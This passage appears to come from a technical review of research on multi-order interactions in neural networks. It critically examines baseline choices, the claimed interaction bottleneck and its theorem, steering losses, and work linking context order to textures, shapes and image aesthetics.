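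Another reply is to use the conditional approach, which makes the inputs more natural by filling in the missing variables with values that are plausible given the visible ones. This mixes properties of the data into the measurement. Suppose the network outputs x₁, and x₂ always equals x₁ in the data. Both are 1 in this input and 0 on average. If only x₂ is visible, the conditional approach fills in x₁ as 1, so v({2}) = 1. This gives Δv = 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, which looks like redundancy between the two variables even though the network ignores x₂.

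The simpler baselines also have problems. Zero and mean values can add dots and edges to a picture, while blurring keeps its coarse shapes and colours. Ren and colleagues repeated their measurements on one network, ResNet-18, with zero instead of the mean and reached the same main conclusion about adversarial examples. This gives the conclusion some support, but the test is fairly weak because zero and mean values both produce flat patches.

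### Learning the baseline values

Zhang's group has also tried to find the right baseline values by optimization. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021) argue in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values* that a baseline should switch off the patterns that involve the masked variable without switching on new ones, even if it doesn't look natural.

Their example is a network that computes w(a − 2)(b − 3) for an input with a = 3 and b = 4. With baseline values of 2 for a and 3 for b, masking either variable makes the product 0, so the only nonzero Harsanyi interaction is that of the pair, which equals w. With a baseline value of 1 for both variables, there are four nonzero interactions: 2w for the empty set, −4w for a, −3w for b and 6w for the pair. The network and the input are the same, but the pair's interaction is six times as large. For a product like this, the pair's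 interaction is w multiplied by the difference between each variable's actual value and its baseline, which here gives w × 2 × 3.

Ren and colleagues prove that k wrong baseline values can turn one such pattern into up to 2ᵏ. They therefore define the best baseline values as those that leave the fewest salient interactions. Counting all interactions takes too much computation, so their method adjusts the baseline values to shrink the contributions of single variables in small contexts, where the extra patterns tend to appear. For images, these contexts contain up to 20 per cent of the variables.

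One experiment compared baselines by masking random parts of 20 images from each of two datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). Each baseline's score was the sum of the absolute Harsanyi interactions in the masked images, minus the sum for white noise, divided by the sum for the original images. A low ratio means masking removed most patterns and added few.

| Baseline | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
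|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Mean | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blurred | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Conditional | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned | 0.22 | 0.12 |

Among the four existing methods, the mean was the best for digits and the worst for photographs, so none of them is a safe default. The learned values did best on both, partly because they are chosen to leave few interactions.

Ren and colleagues also tested their method on 100 artificial formulas whose correct baseline values, 0 or 1, they could work out. The learned values were closer to the correct one in 98 to 99 per cent of cases, and in 87 to 92 per cent of cases on a second set of formulas from earlier work by other researchers. "Correct" here means the value that gives the simplest explanation, which is the same principle that the method uses. The tests therefore show that the method usually identifies these values, but they don't establish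 that the simplest explanation is the right one.

On a real network that predicts income, the learned baselines gave occupation more importance than marital status. Ren and colleagues call this result "somewhat consistent with our life experience", but that agreement is weak evidence, because a network may well rely on marital status even if people think it shouldn't.

Learned baselines pose a more specific problem for strength profiles. The method deliberately shrinks contributions in small contexts, including the low-order interactions, so weak low orders in a profile could just be a result of the baseline. Similarly, a short AND-OR formula is less impressive if the baseline values were chosen to make it short.

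### Faster methods

The procedure of Deng and colleagues runs the network about a million times per image to measure just 200 pairs of input variables. Methods from 2025 and 2026 estimate interactions from far fewer runs by first fitting a simpler model to the network's outputs on masked inputs. Most of these methods estimate indices that average over all context sizes, but some could also estimate interactions separately for each size.

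*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) uses decision trees as the simpler model. Its method, ProxySHAP, runs the network on a sample of masked inputs and trains the trees to predict the network's output from the list of visible variables. It then calculates the trees' interactions exactly, which is fast because each leaf of a tree depends on only a few variables. An optional last step uses the trees' prediction errors to correct the result.

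Thies and colleagues tested ProxySHAP on 54 datasets, including some with more than 1,000 variables. Its squared error, relative to the size of the true interactions, was often several orders of magnitude lower than that of earlier methods. In many of the tabular datasets, the model under study was built from trees, which may favour ProxySHAP because it also uses trees, but it did well on other kinds of models too. The correction step is less dependable. For pairwise interactions, Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly when inputs have fewer than 30 variables or when the number of sampled inputs is much larger than the number of variables. Otherwise it can add more noise than it removes.

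ProxySHAP could in principle produce multi-order interactions. Its general formula averages Δv with weights that depend on the context size, and putting all the weight on size m gives I^(m). Thies and colleagues report results for Shapley and Banzhaf interactions but not for this case, which would be harder because the correction for I^(m) can only use masked inputs with m, m + 1 or m + 2 visible variables. With 256 patches and equal sampling of all sizes, these inputs make up about 1 per cent of the sample.

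Sparse recovery is designed for long inputs to language models. *SPEX* (2025) writes the output as a weighted sum of parity functions, each of which depends on whether the number of masked variables in some set is odd or even. The variables can be words, whole documents or image patches. SPEX assumes that most weights are close to zero, so a limited number of masked inputs is enough to find the others. *ProxySPEX* (2025) fits decision trees first and calculates the weights from them. In its tests, removing the variables that ProxySPEX identified as most influential changed the output more than removing those identified by a linear model without interactions. With the same number of masked inputs, SPEX outperformed the linear model only on sentiment analysis.

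The formula from either method predicts the output for any masking, so one could calculate I^(m) from it. But a strength profile averages over many pairs, most of which may interact only weakly, and a sparse formula sets many weak interactions to exactly zero. Decision trees do the same for variables that never occur together on a path. The profile would then mostly describe the strong interactions and could differ quite a bit from a profile based on random contexts, where noise makes the weak interactions too large.

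Tensor networks store a very large table as a set of small connected ones. Kim and Lee use them to calculate the Faith-Shap index exactly for up to 20 variables in under ten seconds, up to 280 times as fast as a direct calculation. This speeds up only the arithmetic, since the method still needs all 1,048,576 of the neural network's outputs for 20 variables. The index doesn't separate context orders, but anyone who has the full table of outputs can calculate I^(m) directly.

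The method of Heidari and colleagues comes closest to measuring multi-order interactions. They fit a tensor network to the outputs and use a number t to keep track of the context size, multiplying Δv for each context of m variables by tᵐ and adding up the results. For variables 1 and 2 of the toy network, the sum is

3 + 4t + t²

The coefficients are the totals of Δv for contexts of zero, one and two variables. Dividing them by the number of contexts of each size (one, two and one, respectively) gives the multi-order interactions, which are 3, 2 and 1. The tensor network can evaluate the whole sum for a given t without going through the contexts one by one. Evaluating it at n − 1 different values of t is enough to find all the coefficients.

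The appendix's formula for pairs leaves out a factor that the derivation for single variables includes. For the toy network, the appendix's formula would give 3 − 2t, which sorts the effects by set order instead of context order. Anyone who wants multi-order interactions would have to put the factor back.

Accuracy is a bigger obstacle. On a diabetes dataset with about ten variables, Heidari and colleagues compared their estimates with exact values by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two match up to scale. The similarity was 0.99 for single variables but only 0.64 for pairs and 0.14 for triples. An earlier method, KernelSHAP-IQ, did about as well with 1,000 runs of the network per input (0.98, 0.63 and 0.18) but took much longer. These figures are for averages over all context sizes, and errors at individual sizes could be larger. The tensor network also fits poorly where the neural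 network's output saturates or changes abruptly, although Heidari and colleagues found that a larger tensor network or a narrower range of inputs helped.

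## Why medium-sized contexts show the weakest interactions

Two input variables usually interact most strongly when nearly all the others are absent or nearly all are present, and most weakly when about half are present. Deng and colleagues named this pattern the representation bottleneck in 2021, and later the interaction bottleneck, because they believe networks have trouble learning interactions in medium-sized contexts. But there are far more medium-sized contexts than very small or very large ones, and averaging over them can make an interaction look weak even if it is strong in every context.

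### The U-shaped profile

The strength profile J^(m) compares the average size of interactions across context orders. In the 2021 experiments, it was usually U-shaped, high for m below 0.1n and above 0.9n and low near 0.5n. For an image of 256 patches, interactions are usually strong when fewer than about 26 or more than about 230 other patches are visible, and weak when about 128 are.

Deng and colleagues found this shape in six convolutional networks, which scan images with small filters. They also found it in fully connected networks trained on a 12-column table of census data and a 10-column table about TV commercials. They measured stronger high-order interactions for the tables than for the images, and suggest that classifying tabular data depends mainly on these interactions, which forces the networks to learn them.

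In December 2025, Deng and colleagues reported the same U-shaped curve in five vision transformers (image networks built on the attention mechanism of language models), five networks for point clouds and four language models, including BERT. The U shape was present by the tenth epoch, or pass through the training data, and remained until training ended.

J^(m) leaves out the weight w^(m), which falls as m grows, so the right-hand side of the U matters less for the output than its height suggests. The low values in the middle are also ambiguous, because effects from different contexts can cancel. In the toy network with −6 in place of −2, the interactions between variables 1 and 2 are 3, 0 and −3. Their absolute values form a small U, although Δv is either 3 or −3 in every context.

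### The proposed explanation

Deng and colleagues explain the U by how networks learn. Their theorem estimates how much each context order contributes to a training step, in four stages:

1. A training step changes the network's parameters in proportion to the gradient of v(N), which is the list of rates at which the output changes with each parameter.
2. The formula for v(N) splits the output into single-variable effects and interactions, so the gradient splits the same way. The share of each pair at each order is w^(m) times the gradient of I^(m)(i,j), where w^(m) = (n − 1 − m)/(n(n − 1)).
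3. I^(m)(i,j) is the average of Δv over C(n−2,m) contexts. Its gradient is therefore the average of C(n−2,m) separate gradients.
4. The theorem assumes that these gradients are zero on average, have the same variance at every order and vary independently from context to context. An average of k such quantities shrinks in proportion to 1/√k.

The learning strength at order m is therefore proportional to

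F^(m) = (n − m − 1) / √C(n−2,m)

leaving out factors that are the same at every order. A census record with 12 columns has one context at order 0, 252 at order 5 and one at order 10. The learning strength at order 5 is about 3 per cent of that at order 0. At order 10 it recovers to 9 per cent, held down by the weight w^(m).

Deng and colleagues call the number of contexts "contextual variability" and write that learning strength is "inversely proportional" to it. But their formula divides by the square root of this number, so 252 contexts reduce the strength by a factor of about 16, not 252. They also write that medium-sized contexts have the largest gradient variance. In the theorem, however, gradients for single contexts have the same variance at every order, and the averaged gradient is smallest at medium orders.

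The 2021 measurements fit neither description. In a ResNet-18 after 40 epochs of training, Deng and colleagues found that the standard deviation along the gradients' main direction of variation was 0.40 with 5 per cent of the patches visible, 0.87 with half and 1.55 with 95 per cent. They consider these differences negligible compared with the differences in the number of contexts.

### Where the theorem runs into trouble

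Taken literally, the theorem predicts a dip that is far too deep. With 256 patches, the learning strength in the middle would be about 10⁻³⁸ of its value at order 0. Even with only 5 per cent of the patches visible, it would have fallen to about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ of that value. Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) raise this objection in *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of Graph Neural Networks*, arguing that if the formula alone determined what networks learn, networks with many inputs could learn no medium- or high-order interactions, although some tasks that networks perform well require them.

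Deng and colleagues avoid the problem by replacing n with a much smaller number n′ when they compare the formula with measured profiles. They argue that networks represent their inputs redundantly, so the effective number of dimensions is lower than the number of patches. This is plausible, but they offer no independent way to determine n′, and a curve with an adjustable depth is easier to fit.

The formula can't produce every U-shaped curve, even if n′ can be chosen freely. The curve's right end is always 1/(n′ − 1) as high as its left end, and it only turns upwards at the right if n′ is at least 7, so the right end of a U can be at most a sixth as high as the left. The formula therefore doesn't fit networks whose highest-order interactions are nearly as strong as their lowest-order ones.

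The numbers are absurdly small mainly because of the assumption of independence. Two random contexts that each contain half the patches have about half of their patches in common, so the network often responds to them in similar ways. The gradients then share a part that averaging doesn't remove.

Deng and colleagues tested the zero-mean assumption on the first layer of a ResNet-18, using ten images with ten pairs and 1,000 contexts each. The averages were small compared with the spread. For example, after 40 epochs and with half the patches visible, the average along the main direction was 0.0003 and the standard deviation was 0.87. But the average in the theorem covers about 10⁷⁵ contexts, which would shrink its random part to about 10⁻³⁸, far smaller than even a true mean of 0.0003.

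The test also pools the gradients of all pairs, whereas the theorem requires each pair's gradients to cancel across contexts. If the gradient is +1 in every context for one pair and −1 in every context for another, the pooled average is zero and the assumption seems to hold, even though the gradients don't cancel within either pair.

Wu and colleagues tested whether the gradients follow a normal distribution and found that they clearly don't. This doesn't refute the theorem, because its proof doesn't use a normal distribution.

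An interaction that contributes little to a training step won't necessarily stay small. All context orders share the same parameters, so a step driven by low-order interactions also changes the medium-order ones.

### What averaging does by itself

A U-shaped curve of interaction strength against context size can appear without any learning. Suppose we fill the table of outputs v(S) with independent random numbers. For a given pair (i,j), each Δv combines four of these numbers, and no two contexts of the same size share any of them. I^(m)(i,j) is therefore an average of C(n−2,m) independent numbers, and its typical size is proportional to 1/√C(n−2,m).

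For 12 variables, the theorem's learning strength and the interaction strength of a random table compare as follows, with both set to 1 at order 0:

| Context order | Number of contexts | Learning strength in the theorem | Interaction strength of a random table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 45 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 45 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
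| 9 | 10 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.09 | 1 |

The random table shows a perfectly symmetrical U, even though it has no structure and involves no training. The theorem applies the same arithmetic to gradients, with the additional weight w^(m).

The measured profiles confirm that trained networks are not random tables. For images, Deng and colleagues estimated each interaction from 100 contexts. If the effects were fully independent, the estimates at every sampled order between the two extremes would be about a tenth as large as those at the extremes. The profile would drop steeply just after order 0, stay flat, and rise sharply at the last order. Instead, the reported profiles are still high when 5 or 95 per cent of the patches are visible.

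Medium-sized contexts may show the weakest interactions because they differ more from one another than small or large contexts do. With 5 per cent of the patches visible, every context is nearly blank, and with 95 per cent visible, every context is nearly the whole picture. With half visible, one context may contain a horse's head and the next its legs and some grass. Deng and colleagues offer a similar intuition, which is more convincing than an explanation based on the number of contexts. It suggests that medium-order interactions are inconsistent rather than absent.

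One could test this by plotting the average absolute value of Δv at each order next to the strength profile. If only the profile dips, the network still combines the two patches in medium-sized contexts, but in ways that vary by context. The ratio that Ren and colleagues use to detect cancellation would provide the same information.

### The U before training

Measuring untrained networks directly tests whether learning causes the U-shaped pattern. Using the code of Deng and colleagues, Wu and colleagues measured randomly initialized versions of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and MLP-Mixer, which uses fully connected layers to exchange information between all image patches. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, interactions were already much stronger at low and high orders than at middle orders. Wu and colleagues report that 200 epochs of training changed these profiles only slightly.

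This is the strongest evidence against the proposed explanation. A theorem about parameter updates can't explain a pattern that exists before the first update, though it might help explain why training doesn't remove it. Deng and colleagues conclude that the U is intrinsic to how networks learn because it appears early. But a curve measured at epoch 10 can't show whether training created the U. Their 2025 paper doesn't cite Wu's study.

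Wu and colleagues instead attribute the U in convolutional networks to small filters, which connect each patch mainly to its neighbours and so favour low-order interactions. This doesn't explain why high-order interactions are also strong, and MLP-Mixer, which has no such restriction, had a similar profile before training. Cancellation between contexts would apply to both networks, so it seems the more likely common cause, although nobody has measured how much of the U it accounts for.

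### Steering a network towards chosen context orders

If the U were purely a product of averaging, training could never change it. Deng and colleagues showed that it can, using two additional training losses (a loss is a quantity that training tries to make small). Both losses use the difference between the outputs for two masked versions of the same input:

Δu(r₁,r₂) = average of [v(S₂) − (r₂/r₁) · v(S₁)]

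S₂ is a random set containing a fraction r₂ of the variables, and S₁ is a subset of S₂ containing a smaller fraction r₁ of all the variables. The factor r₂/r₁ cancels the effects of single variables, because their total grows on average in proportion to the number of variables present.

In the toy network with its original −2, let r₁ be 1/2 and r₂ be 1. S₂ is then the full input, which has an output of 2. S₁ is one of the six pairs, whose outputs are 3, 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, which average 1. This gives Δu = 2 − 2 × 1 = 0. Variable 4 adds 1 to the full output and an average of 1/2 to the pairs. The factor of 2 doubles that 1/2 to 1, so the two contributions cancel in Δu.

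The rest is a weighted sum of interactions. Averaged over all pairs, the toy network's interactions are 0.5, 0 and −0.5 at context orders 0, 1 and 2. Their weights in Δu are 1, 2 and 1, so the sum is again 0.5 + 0 − 0.5 = 0. In general, the weight rises steadily up to about order r₁n and then falls to zero just below order r₂n. Orders around r₁n therefore have the most weight in Δu, but it also includes all the lower ones.

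The encouraging loss L⁺ trains the network to pick the correct class when the values of Δu for every class are used as its scores. The suppressing loss L⁻ trains the network to make the class probabilities calculated from Δu as equal as possible, so that Δu carries no information about the class. Adding either loss to the ordinary classification loss, with a factor that sets its strength, makes training take about two to three times as long.

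Both losses worked roughly as intended. When Deng and colleagues encouraged interactions in the range from 0.3n to 0.7n in AlexNet, interaction strength rose in that range. Encouraging two separate ranges at once produced a curve with two peaks. The U-shaped curve is therefore common but not inevitable, and a network can learn interactions that stay consistent across many medium-sized contexts if its training rewards them.

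### How the steered networks performed

For image recognition, Deng and colleagues compared ordinary networks with three types of steered network. They used L⁻ to suppress orders above 0.7n in the low-order networks, L⁺ to encourage orders from 0.3n to 0.7n in the middle-order networks, and L⁻ to suppress orders below 0.5n in the high-order networks. They also trained steered networks on tabular data to test resistance to adversarial attacks. The table gives results for AlexNet on CIFAR-10 and, in the last column, for an eight-layer network on the census data.

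| Network | Accuracy (%) | Training loss | Loss gap | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-order | 86.97 | 0.093 | 0.384 | 44.65 |
| Ordinary | 88.52 | 0.004 | 0.580 | 39.33 |
| Middle-order | 86.65 | not reported | not reported | 18.10 |
| High-order | 88.68 | 0.004 | 0.761 | 2.02 |

Across three architectures and two image datasets, the middle-order networks were less accurate than the ordinary ones in five of six comparisons, though the accuracies were close. These results don't suggest that weak medium-order interactions hold networks back. Deng and colleagues conclude only that a network needs neither low- nor high-order interactions in particular to classify well, which makes "bottleneck" a rather strong word for the weakness at medium orders.

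### Generalization

The loss gap (test loss minus training loss) was smallest for the low-order networks and largest for the high-order ones in all four image comparisons of the 2025 paper. Deng and colleagues conclude that low-order interactions help a network generalize, while high-order interactions help it fit the training data but lead to overfitting.

The accuracies don't support this conclusion for CIFAR-10, where the high-order networks had the highest accuracy for all three architectures. The loss penalizes confident mistakes much more than uncertain ones, so a network that makes slightly fewer mistakes but makes them with more confidence can have both a higher accuracy and a higher test loss. The larger gap may therefore reflect overconfidence more than a failure to recognize new images.

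The high-order networks also did not fit the images better than ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10 the training losses were equal, and on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the ordinary networks had lower losses. The contrast was clearer for the TV commercials, where the high-order network's training accuracy approached 100 per cent while its validation loss kept rising, and the low-order network's training and validation curves almost coincided. The final test accuracies were still similar.

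The losses also affect more than the context order. To suppress high orders, L⁻ compares the complete image with a version that has 30 per cent of its patches masked. Δu becomes uninformative only if the masked version keeps about 70 per cent of the score differences between classes. In effect, the low-order network is also trained on incomplete images, which is a well-known way to reduce overfitting. A comparison with a network trained on the same masked images, but without L⁻, would help separate the effect of masking from that of suppressing high orders.

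### Resistance to attack

The attack on the census networks changed the input in up to 100 small steps, each chosen to increase the loss, with a limit of 0.6 on the total change to each variable. Among both the five-layer and eight-layer networks, the low-order ones resisted the attack best and the high-order ones worst. The ranking was the same for the TV commercials, but the differences were much smaller. With eight layers, accuracy under attack ranged from 28.86 per cent for the low-order network to 20.58 per cent for the high-order one.

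These networks were trained differently from the image networks. According to the appendix of the 2021 paper, Deng and colleagues combined L⁺ and L⁻ for the low- and high-order networks and used only L⁺ for the middle-order ones. They multiplied the extra losses by 10 for the low- and middle-order networks and by 1 for the high-order networks. The networks being compared therefore differ in the type and weight of their extra losses as well as in context order.

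On the census data, the middle-order network's accuracy under attack was less than half that of the ordinary network. This is also hard to explain by high-order interactions alone, because they are strong in the ordinary network and the middle-order network shifts the emphasis away from them, which should make it more robust. Perhaps the ordinary network's strong low-order interactions protect it, or perhaps the encouraging loss itself makes networks fragile. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the order of interactions doesn't fully determine robustness.

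### Random and surrounding masks

Deng and colleagues also tested whether high-order networks rely more on an object's overall structure. They masked image patches in two ways. Random masking scatters the gaps over the whole image, which breaks up the object's shape. Surrounding masking covers the edges of the image and leaves one connected region in the middle. A network that relies on structure should be more accurate with surrounding masks, and the area between the two accuracy curves measures this difference.

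The area was largest for high-order networks. Low-order networks showed little difference on CIFAR-10 and did better with random masks on Tiny-ImageNet. Deng and colleagues repeated the test with the visible region placed randomly instead of in the centre, and the high-order networks again had a larger area than the ordinary ones.

However, this result largely follows from the training losses. The loss for high-order networks trains them to give uninformative answers when half the patches are missing at random, so they do badly on randomly masked images. The same loss barely affects their performance on the surrounding masks, because a random selection of patches hardly ever forms one solid block. The low-order networks learn to preserve their scores when random patches are missing, which helps them with random masks in particular. The experiment shows that the losses work as intended on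 masked inputs, but it is weak evidence that high-order interactions represent structure. A test that disturbs the shape without masking anything, such as shuffling the patches, would avoid this problem.

### Graph networks

Wu and colleagues also studied graph neural networks, which process connected objects, such as the atoms of a molecule. A molecule doesn't come with a fixed list of connections for the network, so the designer has to choose them. In the study, EGNN linked each atom to its K nearest neighbours, and Molformer linked every atom to every other. Wu and colleagues removed absent atoms from the graph instead of replacing them with a baseline value.

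These networks readily learned medium-order interactions. When the task was to predict a property of small molecules, the untrained networks' interactions were strongest with at most 30 per cent of the atoms present. After training, EGNN's interactions were strongest with 50 to 80 per cent present. When the task was to predict the total energy of a system of ten particles, EGNN's strongest interactions moved to between 70 and 90 per cent of the particles present.

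This contradicts the idea that networks in general can't learn medium orders, in a case where the theorem makes a testable prediction. With ten variables, the formula predicts that learning strength at the middle orders is about 7 per cent of its value at order 0, without an adjusted n′. The evidence is limited, though, because Wu and colleagues calculated the molecular profiles from only the ten molecules with the smallest prediction errors. They also had to leave out order 0 because the networks can't process an empty graph.

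Their results for predictions about individual atoms or particles are less informative about the U-shaped pattern. These results measure the size of the change in one atom's prediction when another atom is removed. This is a contribution, not an interaction in the sense of Δv, and because its size is never negative, effects in different contexts can't cancel.

Wu and colleagues used the profiles to improve the networks. Every ten epochs, their method finds the context order whose strength has grown the most. If the growth exceeds a threshold, it moves K halfway towards that order and rebuilds the graphs. On QM7, a collection of about 7,000 molecules, this reduced EGNN's prediction error from 68.2 to 53.1.

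Measuring interactions may not explain much of this gain. Connecting all the atoms in the last layer reduced the error to 55.3, which differs from 53.1 by less than the standard deviation of either result over three runs. For the particle systems, the method ended up connecting every particle to every other. The profiles may be a convenient guide for choosing K, but the baselines don't include the obvious comparison of trying several fixed values of K.

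Wu and colleagues argue more generally that a network whose profile differs from the best network's must have a higher loss. This assumes that only one profile can achieve the lowest loss, but the similar accuracies of the steered image networks suggest that two networks can perform equally well with different profiles.

### MogaNet

*MogaNet* presents a convolutional network designed to strengthen medium-order interactions. Its main block applies filters with three different spacings between the pixels they combine, intended for low-, medium- and high-order interactions. A gate then controls how much of each result is passed on. A second block redistributes information among the network's channels, which are parallel maps of different features.

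With 25 million parameters, the network classified 83.4 per cent of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 82.1 per cent for ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network with 29 million. A baseline without the two blocks scored 82.2 per cent and had a lower profile at medium orders. Adding the blocks one at a time raised both the profile at medium orders and the accuracy.

But the accuracy may have risen for other reasons, because the gate, the wider filters and the exchange between channels could each help by themselves. In a smaller version of the network, the complete design raised accuracy by 2.4 points, from 76.6 to 79.0 per cent. The gate contributed 0.7 points, and replacing a single 7 × 7 filter with filters at the three spacings contributed 0.5. Filter spacing also concerns distance within the image, which the context order doesn't measure.

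The steering losses change the interaction profile without changing the architecture, so they offer a cleaner test. Accuracy was usually slightly lower when medium-order interactions were stronger. The design's success doesn't confirm the bottleneck idea, even if that idea inspired it.

### The comparison with human vision

Deng and colleagues believe the U-shaped curve shows a difference between networks and people. In their view, people learn little from a few scattered patches of a photograph, a great deal from half of it, and almost nothing from further patches once they have seen nearly all of it. Networks supposedly do the reverse. Deng and colleagues illustrate this with a picture of a horse but report no experiment with human participants.

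The comparison also mixes up contributions and interactions. What a person learns from one more patch corresponds to that patch's contribution, while the strength profile measures interactions, which describe how contributions change as the context grows.

An observer might recognize nothing from a few patches and everything from most of the image, and improve fastest when half of the patches are visible. If we assume for simplicity that all patches are equally informative, a patch's contribution rises up to the halfway point and falls after it. By the difference property, a pair's interaction is then positive before the halfway point, zero at it and negative after it. If recognition follows a typical S-shaped curve, with most of the improvement between 30 and 70 per cent of the patches, the strongest interactions occur at about 40 and 60 per cent. This human-like observer would therefore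 also have weaker interactions with half the image visible than at the orders on either side.

This observer would differ from a network at the ends of the profile. Its interactions would be close to zero when very few or nearly all of the patches are visible, while the networks' interactions are strong. That may be a real difference in how people and networks recognize objects. But at the lowest orders the network is reacting to a nearly blank picture unlike its training data, which may have little to do with how it recognizes a whole horse. Researchers could compare the two directly by asking people to name objects in the same masked pictures and calculating a human profile in the same way.

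## Textures, shapes and other visual patterns

Zhang's group has also used the context order to describe what image networks recognize. In *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy of Visual Concepts in DNNs*, Cheng, Chu and colleagues (2021) sort visual concepts, the patterns a network responds to, into three classes. They link simple, local concepts to interactions at low context orders, moderately complex concepts to middle orders, and complex, global concepts to high orders. Their heatmaps of the pixels that collaborate most with a chosen pair highlight edges, colours and small pieces of texture at low orders, and larger parts at middle orders.

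Cheng and colleagues use these classes to reinterpret the distinction between textures, such as marble, and shapes, such as a bicycle frame. Their evidence comes from ResNets, the standard convolutional networks of the time, so it doesn't cover vision transformers.

### Three kinds of texture

According to Cheng and colleagues, networks encode textures in three ways:

- At low orders, they learn the typical mix of local colours, which also fits other patches of the same texture.
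- At middle orders, they memorize specific, medium-sized pieces of texture, which helps to distinguish similar textures.
- At high orders, they learn textures that fill much of a picture, such as sky, sea or grassland.

To test the difference between low and middle orders, researchers started with KTH-TIPS-2b, a dataset with 11 texture categories. Combining images from each pair of categories gave 55 new categories, and combining images from each set of three gave another 165. They trained ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 on 11, 66 and 231 categories, divided each image into a 32 × 32 grid and calculated the strength profile. With more categories, the middle orders became weaker relative to the others.

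Cheng and colleagues explain that a finer task removes ambiguous combinations of patches and leaves only the few that distinguish similar textures. But they also write that networks use middle-order interactions when low-order ones can't separate the categories, which should happen more often with 231 categories than with 11. The theory could have explained either result, so this result gives it little support. The finer task also differed in kind, because it required the network to recognize which textures occur together.

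They also claim that low-order interactions represent common features that consistently favour one category. Their evidence is the cancellation ratio, which is high when Δv rarely changes sign between contexts. In ResNets with standard 3 × 3 filters, the ratio was higher at low orders than at middle orders, which fits the idea that cancellation contributes to the U-shaped profile. This result is weaker evidence for common features, because the ratio compares contexts within one image, not across images. The pattern also depends on the architecture, as the higher orders were more consistent in networks with 7 × 7 or 11 × 11 filters.

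### Shapes under noise

Cheng and colleagues call the encoding of a pattern flexible if the strength profile changes a lot when they add random noise to the training images. They used the 30 largest categories of Caltech-101, a collection of object photographs, to study shapes and the set with 66 categories to study textures. They trained ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 without noise and with noise of standard deviation 0.1 and 0.15. The profiles changed more for textures than for shapes.

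The researchers suggest that a network can encode marble as either many small repeating pieces or a few larger ones, but has to encode a bicycle using parts such as the frame. A simpler explanation is that the texture networks may have needed to change more, because pixel noise damages fine texture more than outlines. The two datasets also differ in their images and number of categories. A fairer test would use the same images for both tasks and choose noise levels that reduce accuracy equally.

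### Bird heads and wrong labels

The most convincing experiment tests high-order interactions. Cheng and colleagues pasted bird heads onto images from Tiny-ImageNet and trained ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 on two tasks. Some networks had to distinguish complete heads from partial ones, while others only had to detect whether a head was present, for which a beak or an eye is enough. The networks that needed the complete head had relatively stronger high-order interactions, and the result varied little between training runs.

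The two tasks differ mainly in how much of the head the network has to check, so few other differences could explain the results. The comparison suggests that high context orders reflect patterns with many necessary parts. It doesn't show that these patterns are global, since a pasted head covers only part of the picture. In the earlier face example, even a pattern of just ten patches appeared almost entirely at the highest context orders.

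Cheng and colleagues added slight noise to between 30 and 300 training images, gave them random labels and trained ResNet-18 on the altered dataset. At context orders above 0.8n, interactions were more positive on average for the mislabelled images than for normal ones. A mislabelled image can contain any texture or shape, so strong high-order interactions may reflect memorization rather than a particular kind of visual pattern.

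### From context order to texture or shape

Cheng and colleagues also sorted ImageNet photographs by the strength of their interactions at a context order of 0.9n, relative to the total change in output between the fully masked and the complete image. Combined with the distinction between textures and shapes, this gives four groups:

| | Weak high-order interactions | Strong high-order interactions |
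|---|---|---|
| Texture | Rape blossoms, stone walls | Mergansers on the sea, black grouse |
| Shape | Mountain bikes, rocking chairs | Hourglasses, irons |

The context order determines only the columns. A separate method determines the rows, using the confidence of one network biased towards textures and another biased towards shapes. Textures and shapes each occur in both columns, so the context order can't be used to distinguish them.

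It doesn't show whether a pattern is local, either, because the context cells are scattered over the image. When 5 per cent of the 1,024 cells are visible, only about five pairs of visible cells share a border on average, so the image contains few continuous pieces of texture larger than one cell.

The context order is more closely related to how much evidence the network needs. Suppose a meadow fills half the grid, and the output is 1 as soon as one meadow cell is visible. Two meadow cells interact only if the context contains no other meadow cell. Their average interaction is −1 at context order 0, about −0.03 at order 5 and practically zero at higher orders. If the network needs to see 100 meadow cells instead, the interactions occur mainly in contexts of around 200 cells, although the texture is the same. An object that the network can recognize from any one of its many parts would have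 the same low-order interactions as the first meadow, even though it is a shape.

### A hypothesis about beauty

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *A Hypothesis for the Aesthetic Appreciation in Neural Networks*, suggest that beautiful images strengthen a network's salient patterns and weaken its inessential ones. A pattern is a set of image cells with a Harsanyi interaction U(S), and it is salient if U(S) is large. They call U(S) the "multi-variate interaction", but it is different from the group measure B([A]). They use image classifiers as a stand-in for the brain and exclude beauty that has a direct evolutionary use, such as that of faces.

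An image of 28 × 28 cells has 2⁷⁸⁴ such sets, too many to examine. Cheng and colleagues therefore measure the contributions of single cells in contexts of up to half the image. A cell's contribution is the sum of the Harsanyi interactions of all sets made up of that cell and any cells from the context. They use a list of feature values from inside the network as the output, so the size of a contribution is how much the cell changes this list.

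They don't calculate a beauty score for an image. The nearest thing is the loss they minimize to improve a picture:

loss = average of the smallest 60 per cent of contributions − α · average of the largest 15 per cent

The factor α is 10 for ResNet-18 and 8 for VGG-16, an older convolutional network. A low loss is supposed to mean that a few strong patterns stand out from many weak ones, but an edit that doubles every contribution also lowers the loss. For example, with averages of 1 and 3 and α = 10, the loss falls from −29 to −58, although the strong patterns stand out no more than before.

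Cheng and colleagues tested the hypothesis in three ways. First, they compared photographs with high aesthetic ratings to photographs with low ratings, using two datasets, AVA and CUHK-PhotoQuality. In VGG-16, the highly rated photographs had more large contributions. This fits the hypothesis, but highly rated photographs may also be sharper and have a clearer subject, which could strengthen a classifier's features whether or not people find the picture beautiful.

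Next, they blurred images to remove noise, assuming that this makes the images more beautiful, and found more small contributions. Blurring removes all kinds of detail, so one would expect this result even if the hypothesis were false.

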